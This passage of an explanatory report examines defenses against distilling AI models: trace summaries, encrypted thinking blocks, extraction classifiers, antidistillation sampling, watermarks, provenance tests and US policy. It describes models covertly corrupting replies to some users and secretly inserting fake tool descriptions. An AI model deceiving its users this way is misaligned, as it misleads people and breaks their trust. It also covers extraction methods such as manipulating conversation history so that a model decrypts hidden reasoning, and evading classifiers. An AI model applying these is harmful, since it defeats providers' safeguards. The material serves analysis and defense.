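A provider can leave out the reasoning trace or replace it with a summary. The s1 researchers could still record full traces when they collected their 1,000 examples from Gemini, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now return summaries. In the tests reported in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Claude's summaries were the most concise, GPT-5 mini's were the most verbose, and Gemini's contained a lot of checking.

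Anthropic bills customers for reasoning tokens as output even when it doesn't return the text. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to work out where an answer went wrong. Customers lose less when the trace is barely readable. For example, a hidden GPT-5.5 trace that Willison (2026) quotes consists of notes such as "Need create components. Need include keyboard support." Summaries are also less likely than full traces to leak a password the model has seen.

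To test how much protection summaries give, Anthropic trained one student model on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarized traces. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The second student solved 43 fewer problems, but still 89% as many as the first.

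These two scores alone don't show how much the summaries taught, because that depends on what the student could do before distillation. Three hypothetical starting scores give very different answers:

| Score before distillation | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.4 points | 21.8 points | 72% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
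| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

The gap between the students may also shrink with further training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Oxford and Tübingen started with an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, whose full reasoning traces they could see. They had a weak model expand summaries of those traces into approximate reasoning, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on the result. After fine-tuning, this student did worse than one trained on the original traces. After reinforcement learning, the two did essentially equally well on the harder math tests, and both did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning. The researchers got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

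The paper's explanation is that distillation increases the number of problems a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes reliable. The traces only have to be good enough to produce an occasional success. The experiments covered only math and small students, so the result may not carry over to a large coding model. If it does, summaries mainly hinder labs that can't afford much reinforcement learning. Providers should include reinforcement learning after distillation in their own tests. The paper lists an Anthropic risk report from August 2026 among the evaluations that left out this stage.

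### Restricting the reuse of traces

The provider can't delete a hidden trace after each answer, because the model may need its earlier reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic's API sends the customer an encrypted copy, called a thinking block, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message. A distiller could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by changing the conversation that came before a block. Other researchers had also found a way to recover hidden traces using weaker models from the same family.

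Anthropic responded with a restriction it calls preserved thinking. According to its *Preserved thinking* help page, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the block and continue. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026, but for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account.

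Two further rules limit where a trace can be used. On several models, including the newest, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for a distiller to move saved transcripts to a new account after a ban. Anthropic also prevents many weaker models from reading the traces of stronger ones.

People who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything, but some developers have to rewrite software that shortens long conversations, inserts reminders or changes the available tools partway through. Dropping the thinking blocks avoids the errors but can use many more output tokens, which the customer pays for. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Preserved thinking*, a developer who deletes a password from a conversation must also delete every later thinking block, so Claude continues without that reasoning.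 In return, the API can reuse earlier work more often when conversations are unchanged, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

Because older accounts are exempt, Anthropic can detect when distillers are evading the limits. If extraction falls among new accounts but rises among older ones, distillers have probably bought or taken over older accounts.

### Blocking extraction requests and charging for them

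Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block requests that try to get Claude to repeat its hidden reasoning in some other form. In such designs, a first check that uses little compute usually screens every request, and a slower, more accurate one examines the requests it flags. If the first check wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 1% of those, the provider would block 0.05% of legitimate requests. Anthropic puts its classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, which is reportedly close to the rate for its safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

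That is very low for someone who asks a few questions a day, but a software agent can make hundreds of requests on one task. If the rate were exactly 0.1% per request and the errors were independent, an agent making 200 requests would run into at least one wrongful block on 18% of its tasks:

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

The classifier's errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as research on how models reason, so a few customers would run into them constantly and most would never notice the classifier.

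A fall in blocked requests may mean that distillers have given up or that they have found wording the classifier misses. Anthropic could tell which only if its own testers kept attacking the system.

Charging for blocked requests makes repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic resumed this on September 24, 2026, but only for safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. It also tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying. The idea isn't new, since Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* told developers in 2025 that they would pay for output up to the point of refusal. If an attempt costs *c* and the provider blocks a share *b* of attempts, the average price of a success is

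$$\frac{c}{1-b}$$

If blocked requests are charged at the normal price *c*, a distiller who is blocked nine times out of ten pays 10*c* for each success, instead of the *c* they would pay if blocked requests were free. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an average honest customer would spend about a thousandth of their bill on requests that were wrongly blocked. When a proxy uses a stolen API key, the key's owner pays instead of the distiller. If the number of repeated attempts stayed the same after September 24, the price was too low to discourage them.

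### What the 90 to 99% fall measures

Anthropic says "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is good evidence that the defenses obstruct one valuable kind of extraction. But distillers can still train on Claude's final answers, or use Claude to grade a student model's work and write training tasks. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so distillers who evade the classifier make the reported fall look larger.

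A 99% fall in data doesn't mean that student models learn 99% less. A campaign that would have collected 10 million traces would still get 100,000, a hundred times as many as s1 used. The reduction would hurt a lab that wants broad coverage of programming much more than one that wants to improve a single skill.

### Making traces bad for training

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to show users full traces that are nearly useless for training. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small proxy model as a stand-in. It computes the change in the proxy's weights that would most quickly increase the proxy's errors on a chosen test, written *g*, and makes a copy of the proxy with a small step in that direction. For each possible next token, it then compares the two versions' probabilities:

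$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\,\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x;\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's weights and $\epsilon$ for the size of the step. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, $\Delta$ is positive, and training on that token would tend to damage a student in the same way. The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

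$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose that a teacher has three possible words for the next step of a math solution, with $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Δ | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 60% | −1 | 33.8% |
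| consider | 35% | 1 | 53.6% |
| perhaps | 5% | 2 | 12.6% |

The teacher model still generates words to which it assigns some probability, but the defense makes it more likely to choose those that would harm a student model trained on them. The word the teacher would otherwise be most likely to choose becomes much less likely, so the defense also makes the teacher worse.

Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The teacher kept an accuracy of 70% while producing traces that left the student worse at math than before distillation. Making the traces useless by raising the temperature instead lowered the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The method is clearly better than adding random noise, but the teacher still loses a lot of accuracy. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues,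 2026) puts the loss at about a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy for a drop of about 40% in the student's. Every customer would get that less accurate teacher, and few would pay for it.

The altered traces can also look strange. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and endless repetition, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language after an English question. Both papers propose methods that produce more natural text, and the method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* draws on research into which sentences matter most to a model's reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead rewrite traces after the teacher has finished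 them. The 2025 method does this partly by removing the places where the model talks to itself, and human judges helped confirm that the information survived.

Using the same models and 5,231 grade-school math questions, Libon and colleagues showed that a distiller could easily undo most of the original method's effect. Cleaning repetitive passages out of the traces raised the student's score above its starting level at every setting where the teacher still scored at least 70%. With twice as many queries and some retries after wrong answers, the student recovered almost all of the normal benefit of distillation at the three weakest settings. A provider can't easily forbid retries, because honest customers also ask again when an answer is wrong.

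The student gained about 5 more points when the distiller could write the start of the teacher's answer. Anthropic removed this option with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek's API still offers it, so the same defense could work better on one company's API than on another's.

Reinforcement learning defeats the method too. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a student trained on the defended teacher's traces caught up with one trained on ordinary traces when the teacher had lost 10% or 30% of its accuracy to the defense. The student stayed behind only when the teacher had lost 86%, which left the teacher with little ability worth protecting. The newer methods may hold up better, but the original tests of at least three of them assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

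### Altering suspected distillers' answers in secret

Antidistillation sampling affects every customer. The US security agencies' September advisory instead recommends that providers subtly alter their answers, without telling the user, when they are highly confident that a request is malicious distillation (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*).

There is a reasonable case for altering answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. A block therefore reveals that the provider has noticed the account, whereas an altered answer may go straight into the training data. A lab that suspects alterations also has to spend time and money checking the good answers.

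But the agencies also say these companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. Software can verify many math and coding answers, and a student model can improve even when many of the answers it trains on are wrong, as s1 did.

Wrongly flagged customers are much less likely to catch the alterations. An engineer who asks for one calculation might get a plausible but wrong answer and build on it, whereas after a visible block they could appeal or use another model. Requiring high confidence before altering answers reduces the number of such cases, but in the earlier example about 100 innocent accounts were still flagged after two independent signals. Altering answers to a correctly identified account can also hurt innocent people, because proxy networks mix distillers' requests with those of students and programmers. If the distiller publishes the student model, hospitals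 and software companies that had no part in the distillation may inherit its errors.

Benchmark tests can look like distillation, so researchers might unknowingly publish scores for a model that the provider had deliberately weakened. Customers who got a bad answer for ordinary reasons could also suspect sabotage, and a provider with a policy of secrecy would struggle to reassure them.

Anthropic faced this distrust in June 2026 over limits on an activity other than distillation. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic announced hidden limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. The limits included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03%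 of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Its measures against distillation, by contrast, were to be visible to the user.

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He later added that Anthropic had walked the policy back after widespread outrage among researchers. The policy affected only a small share of traffic, but that evidently didn't reassure people who couldn't tell whether theirs was included.

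Some covert measures are less risky. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions. A distiller who copied those sessions would collect misleading data, while an ordinary programmer might notice nothing, so the measure is easier to defend than a wrong answer about a bridge or a medicine. A provider that follows the agencies' advice should at least make answers less detailed instead of false, have a person approve each case, and announce the practice, although it needn't name the accounts. To find out whether the measure works, the provider would have to train its own student models on the altered answers. It couldn't tell from a distiller's continued purchases, because the distiller may be filtering out the bad answers.

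### Withholding the model

A provider can refuse to sell a model, or sell it only to a few vetted customers. Distillers then get no answers from it, but neither do honest customers, and outside researchers can't examine it. The provider also gives up sales that could pay for its next model.

Withholding answers on one subject has smaller drawbacks than broader limits. Anthropic keeps Claude Fable 5 from answering many cybersecurity questions, which reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's skills in that area. The restriction also deprives people who defend computer networks of a useful assistant. Another compromise is to release a model only to vetted customers at first. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release, so a month of vetted access might have delayed the copying by about a month. Distillation requests from a vetted customer's account would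 be an early sign that the arrangement had failed.

### Distillers can change teachers

Each of these measures protects only one company's models. A distiller who can't get Claude's reasoning can try GPT, Gemini or an open-weight model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable but still drew on another American company's model for cyber skills. So the fall of 90 to 99% at Anthropic could mean more distillation elsewhere. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published comparable figures, and the effect on distillation as a whole will stay unclear until several providers report the same statistic for the same months.

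Switching to another teacher model sets the distiller back if that model is worse for the job. The setback may be small for contest math, where a mid-strength teacher often trains a better student than the strongest one does. It is probably larger for long programming tasks, if only the best models can complete them.

Providers also have a financial reason to tolerate distillers, who pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and given up meaningful revenue. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, two trillion tokens would bring in $20 million, which a smaller provider might find hard to refuse. That provider could also attract honest developers tired of blocked requests and broken software at a stricter competitor. Anthropic is urging other developers and the platforms that host models to build similar defenses. Even if they all did, a distiller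 could still run an open-weight teacher on its own computers and keep every trace.

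## Testing a released model for signs of distillation

When detection and limits on answers fail, the finished student may be the only evidence a provider can examine. Anyone with access to the student's API can send it prompts and study the replies. If the weights are public, an investigator can also measure the probability the student assigns to any text, including text generated by the suspected teacher. Provenance tests use these methods to look for evidence of a model's teacher.

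An investigator who uses only an API can't be sure which model is answering. If Moonshot forwarded some requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, someone testing Kimi through Moonshot's API might have collected Claude's own answers and found a perfect match with Claude. *Forty Questions* (2026) offers a partial check that identifies a model from its one-word answers to forty prompts such as "Name a color". It picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. But a company that forwards only some requests could pass this check, so it's safer to test a downloaded copy when there is one.

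### Models that give the wrong name

*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that in July 2026, Kimi K3 introduced itself as Claude in 4 of 10 runs, while no other model in the comparison gave a wrong name unprompted. With only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A parallel study by Greenblatt found that most of the Claude claims came from one phrasing of the question. The Qwen and GPT models Greenblatt used as controls never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each.

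This is some evidence that K3's training data included text by or about Claude, but wrong names are common. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* asked 190 models short identity questions, and about 60% gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another, according to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, but few people would conclude that Anthropic had distilled DeepSeek. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as their developer, and these companies are also likely to be the ones mentioned most in a model's training data.

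A model that gives its correct name may still have been distilled. Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT's outputs, yet Phi-4 didn't have the highest score on the identity test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), probably because its developers had cleaned the relevant training data. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) showed that an API operator can also use a hidden instruction to change the name a model gives. By July 28, Kimi had reportedly stopped presenting itself as Claude (RedUSERS, *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude*, 2026).

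### Similar answers

Students often pick up their teacher's phrasing, so an investigator can give both models the same prompts and compare the answers. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of comparing answers on 19 small models they had distilled from known teachers. Comparing the answers' meaning identified the right teacher out of four for every student of Llama 3.3, but for only one of six students of Qwen3-8B and none of six students of GPT-OSS-120B, both worse than random guessing.

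Models can also resemble each other without distillation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and a modified copy of it.

*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) compares a less superficial feature, the routing patterns of "mixture of experts" models. Many large models have this design, which sends each token to a few of the model's many subnetworks. When the models' internals aren't available, the method trains a stand-in on each model's text and compares the stand-ins instead. It distinguished distilled from undistilled versions of one small model with 100% accuracy, but that result covers only one student architecture and one teacher, R1, and doesn't establish how often the method would wrongly flag unrelated models.

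### Comparing the student with an earlier version

A student that has learned from R1 should find R1's answers more probable than it did before. Looking only at the finished student doesn't work well, because some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues therefore subtract the result for a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student. If $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the text), the score for a candidate teacher's answers *y* is

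$$\text{score}(y) = \ell_{\text{reference}}(y) - \ell_{\text{student}}(y)$$

Suppose the loss on R1's answers falls from 0.90 in the earlier version to 0.50 in the student, and the loss on Claude's answers falls from 0.95 to 0.80. The scores are 0.40 and 0.15, so R1 leads by 0.25. The next step is to test whether that lead is significantly above a threshold set using models of known origin.

This method picked the right teacher for all 19 students. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have trained on R1's outputs. In one small student, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. However, the method needs the student's probabilities, a suitable earlier model and, above all, the teacher's reasoning traces. With only R1's final answers, it identified R1 as the teacher for none of the seven models. This seriously limits its use for detecting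 distillation from closed models whose providers hide the traces.

Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder. With a threshold set using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and raised no false alarms when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list. With a threshold set without the teacher in question, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases, a false positive rate of 26%.

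Another way to set a threshold is to train "shadow models", some on the teacher's traces and others on ordinary reference answers, and see which group the suspect resembles. At a significance level of 2%, *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) identified every distilled suspect this way and flagged no independent models. The study used only one teacher and one base model. Even if the false-positive rate were 2% for all models, someone who tested 50 independent models would have a 64% chance of flagging at least one.

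Rawat and colleagues also examined models of disputed origin. R1 ranked as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was released two months after R1. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top among R1's own possible teachers, but the reference was an old and much smaller DeepSeek model. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the project.

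They ran a second test on R1, based on o1's unusually frequent use of characters outside the basic English set. The test measures how much better a model predicts o1's answers with those characters than with plain codes in their place. This gap was 0.06 to 0.07 for students trained on o1 and 0.94 for R1, so much larger that it may partly reflect the poor reference model. The test also gave a *p*-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a Gemma model included as a clean control, though its gap was only 0.04. With consistent enough data, even a small difference unrelated to distillation is statistically significant.

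### Copied weights

A developer can also start from another model's weights, which leaves different evidence than distillation does. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, so a test of those models for copied weights should detect Qwen, and a test for distillation should detect R1.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test for copied weights relies on the fact that models remember recent training examples slightly better than old ones. The original developer takes a sample of its training examples, notes when the original model saw each one, and measures how probable the suspect finds them. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the two:

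$$\rho\big(\log p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i),\; t_i\big)$$

where $t_i$ is the position of example $x_i$ in the original training run. If the developer shuffled its data, an independent model can show a correlation only by luck, even if it trained on exactly the same text. The *p*-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned copies of open models.

Only someone with the original training order can run this test. It also requires the suspect model's probabilities, which an investigator can estimate from repeated API answers. The researchers tried it on modified copies, not on student models trained only on outputs, so a negative result doesn't rule out distillation.

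### Watermarks that survive training

The strongest tests require the provider to mark its outputs in advance. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced one way to do this. Before each word, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random "green" set of tokens, which the model slightly favors. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the mark by counting the green tokens.

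Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a student trained on such text inherits a faint preference for the same tokens. They call this radioactivity. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, an unexposed student should pick green tokens 25% of the time. Suppose that an investigator scores 100,000 of a student's tokens and finds 25,700 green ones, or 25.7%:

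$$z = \frac{25{,}700 - 0.25 \times 100{,}000}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times 100{,}000}} \approx 5.1, \qquad p \approx 2 \times 10^{-7}$$

An unexposed student would produce a result this extreme about twice in ten million tests.

Sander and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write 100,000 instructions and answers, and trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. Their results depended on the investigator's access to the student, and on whether the provider had kept the answers it gave the distiller:

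| Provider kept the answers | Access to the student | Watermarked share of training data | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weights | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Yes | API only | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No | Weights | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| No | API only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

A student often repeats phrases from its prompt, and if the teacher wrote the prompt, those phrases carry the watermark. The *p*-values are valid only if the investigator excludes these repetitions from the count. Before Sander and colleagues excluded them, a student that had never trained on watermarked text got an average *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the API test. Afterwards the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give for such a student.

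Newer watermarks, including Google's SynthID, choose between plausible words using numbers computed from a key instead of random numbers, so they don't favor any words overall. *TextSeal* (2026) found that these watermarks can also be detected after distillation if the investigator has the student's weights. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to leave a mark that students learn more readily, and it produced stronger evidence of distillation than an ordinary green list for the same loss of text quality.

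For students available only through an API, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test. The provider generates teacher text with its real key and with 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers. For each key, the investigator computes the change in a small clean model's weights that would make it more likely to write that text. The investigator does the same for the suspect's text, removes the components that clean models have in common, and ranks the keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's. With *M* decoys,

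$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{M + 1}$$

so a real key that ranks first among 1,000 gives *p* = 0.001. Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested this on 1,200 students trained on math traces. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. Sander and colleagues' API test detected 29% and 1.3% of the same students.

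At a detection rate of 45%, a positive result is useful, but a negative one is only weak evidence that the student model did not train on the watermarked text. If an investigator initially thought such training was 50% likely, a negative result would lower that probability to about 36%. The investigator also has to guess which skill the student learned. In one version of the experiment, the test caught 96% of the students trained on math when it used problems from the same collection, 3% when it used grade-school math, and none when it used programming tasks.

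Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text using a version of SynthID, mainly to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the mark is sparser in factual text and code, where there are fewer equally good word choices. This is a drawback for detecting distillation, because code is one of the outputs distillers want most. The watermark also came too late for Kimi K3 and for every campaign that Anthropic gave dates for in its September report.

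Only the provider, or someone it authorizes, can run these tests, because they require its key. A provider that tried many keys and reported the best match could make a model appear to be distilled from its own when it was not, so it should deposit the key with a neutral party before testing any model.

### What a small *p*-value proves

The *p*-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the example is strong evidence that the teacher's text influenced the student, but it does not show how the text reached the student. The lab might have opened false accounts or bought access from a reseller. It might also have downloaded a public dataset, scraped web pages that quote the teacher, or trained on the outputs of another model that had learned from the teacher.

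Suppose that the investigator initially considers three explanations. The test has a false positive rate of 0.1% and detects 80% of students exposed to the teacher's text, whatever the route:

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of a positive result | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Exposure through public data or another model | 30% | 80% | 60% |
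| Answers collected in breach of the terms | 20% | 80% | 40% |

Exposure is now almost certain, but a breach is still less likely than not. A smaller *p*-value wouldn't help establish a breach, because it only makes the first row less likely. The amount of exposure can help. If public data usually left a trace so faint that the test detected only 20% of cases of exposure through public data, the probability of a breach would rise to 73%.

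Innocent exposure to another model's outputs is common. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace the models and datasets behind four well-documented open releases. They verified 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, and some were unknown even to the developers. For example, the research model DR Tulu was trained partly on material from a tool called ScholarQA, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The main paper on DR Tulu mentions only OpenAI's models as the source of its training data. A test could correctly find traces of Claude in DR Tulu without showing that its developers had ever queried Claude.

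Developers sometimes have permission to train on another model's outputs. If QwQ-32B did learn from R1, as Rawat and colleagues' test suggests, Alibaba did nothing wrong, because DeepSeek lets anyone distill R1.

A developer can also breach a model's license without leaving any text to detect. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on web pages selected by a filter that had learned from a Llama model's ratings. Whether this broke Llama's license is debatable, but the process did not require training SmolLM3 on any text that Llama wrote. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that using a model to filter or grade training data leaves little or no trace in the trained model's weights.

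### What weakens the evidence

Many ordinary training steps, such as mixing in text from people or other models, also weaken the signs of a teacher. Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training traces carried the watermark, but detected more than 90% of students when at least 75% did.

Paraphrasing replaces some of the teacher's word choices. If one model writes an answer and another rewrites it, Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify as the teacher.

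Further training can hide a watermark from an API test without removing it from the weights. Chang and colleagues' API test did no better than chance after fine-tuning on general reasoning text, even with the most detectable watermark. A test that used the weights and the exact traces from the original training still caught 82% of the students at a false positive rate of 1%. Reinforcement learning weakened the API test much less.

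A lab could weaken the traces of distillation to hide its teacher model, but labs with nothing to hide do many of the same things, so a weak trace isn't a sign of concealment.

### How much proof is enough

A provider needs very little evidence to start an internal investigation. If a released model's answers identify it as Claude or closely resemble Claude's, that is enough reason to spend a few days checking account logs.

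A public accusation needs much more support, because it does damage before anyone has checked it. Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese commentary that also harshly criticizes the accused labs' judgment, points out that evidence given to Congress can hurt a company's finances without being tested in court. It also complains that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking API terms, opening fraudulent accounts and forwarding users' requests. A provenance test can't establish the last two. A provider that bases an accusation on such a test should publish its method, its threshold and its results for models known not to have been trained on the provider's outputs. It should also invite the lab to respond, and claim only that the student model learned from the provider's text.

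In an American civil lawsuit, the provider would usually have to show that its version of events is more likely than not. The 40% probability in the example falls short. But if account records were five times as likely under a breach as under innocent exposure, the probability would rise to 77%. The court would also want to know the test's error rate. The lab's experts would need a way to repeat the test, so the provider might have to share its key with a neutral expert.

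Governments can often impose sanctions on weaker proof than a court would require, and the sanctioned company may never see the evidence. Sanctions can also harm the company's employees and customers, as well as the people who arranged the distillation. Before imposing them, governments should want a provenance test and account records that point to the same lab, and should have someone other than the provider check both.

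Better records would do more than a more sensitive test to show that a model's exposure to a provider's outputs came from a breach of the provider's terms. A provider that keeps the answers it gave to suspicious accounts can check whether the student model shows more signs of training on them than on similar answers the provider never sent to anyone. It could also use a separate watermark key for those accounts. Anthropic's current watermark doesn't allow this because it carries no information about the user. Even a match would not show whether the lab ran the accounts or bought the transcripts from someone who did.

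An auditor with access to the lab's training data could search for those answers directly, and could also find grading and filtering that no test of the finished model would reveal. But the auditor would need trustworthy records. Adhikesaven and colleagues could trace only what developers had disclosed, and a lab under suspicion has a strong incentive to leave things out. To help address this, labs could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each data file with a third party at the time of training. An auditor could then tell whether the lab had later altered a file, but not whether it had left one out from the start.

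## Choosing government penalties and export controls

Contracts and account bans have little effect on a lab in Beijing that American courts can't reach. A government can do more, because it can cut the lab off from American goods, dollars and customers. The US has eight main options:

| Tool | What the government needs | What it affects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | Evidence it is willing to publish | The lab's reputation with customers and investors | Labs whose customers don't mind |
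| Diplomacy | Help from Beijing, or from countries where resellers operate | Resellers outside China | Labs that Beijing protects |
| Entity List | A majority vote of an interagency committee | Exports of US goods, software and technology to the lab | The lab's money, published software, and anyone using its models |
| Blocking sanctions | A declared national emergency and a designation | Nearly all the lab's dealings with Americans, and most dollar payments | Business inside China |
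| Identity checks on API and cloud customers | A new regulation or law | Anonymous resellers | Borrowed or bought identities |
| Limits on model access | A rule defining which models and customers it covers | Sale and resale of the strongest models | Answers that labs already have |
| Tighter chip controls | A Commerce Department rule or an act of Congress | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on modest amounts of data |
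| Procurement bans | An agency order or a law | The government's own use of the lab's models | Private users |

Identity checks would work better if the law required them of every provider, because a distiller could no longer switch to whichever company checks least. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training very large models. The proposal covered rented computers, so checking API customers would need a broader rule.

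Limits on model access depend on what counts as an export. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced license requirements for sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but in May, before companies had to comply, it said it would not enforce them. Those requirements didn't cover a model's answers, which are all a distiller needs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already don't offer their APIs in mainland China, so a legal ban on such access would mainly add penalties for resellers who get around the companies' restrictions.

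### US action up to December 2026

The White House set out its position in NSTM-4, a memorandum of April 23, 2026, signed by Michael Kratsios. It accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop best practices for defense. On penalties, it promised only to "explore a range of measures". It also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, including in making open-weight models.

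*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticizes NSTM-4 for naming no specific penalties. It also faults the White House for ignoring advanced chips, including those that Chinese labs can rent in other countries. IAPS is a think tank that wants stronger action.

On April 24, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security.

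The administration has been more cautious about the Entity List. It nearly added DeepSeek for allegedly contributing to China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). By mid-October the US had not listed any company over distillation, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports. The harshest step against the labs as a group was therefore the September advisory, in which the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly named six of them. In November Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole in its AI chip controls, but *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as a response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief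 executive.

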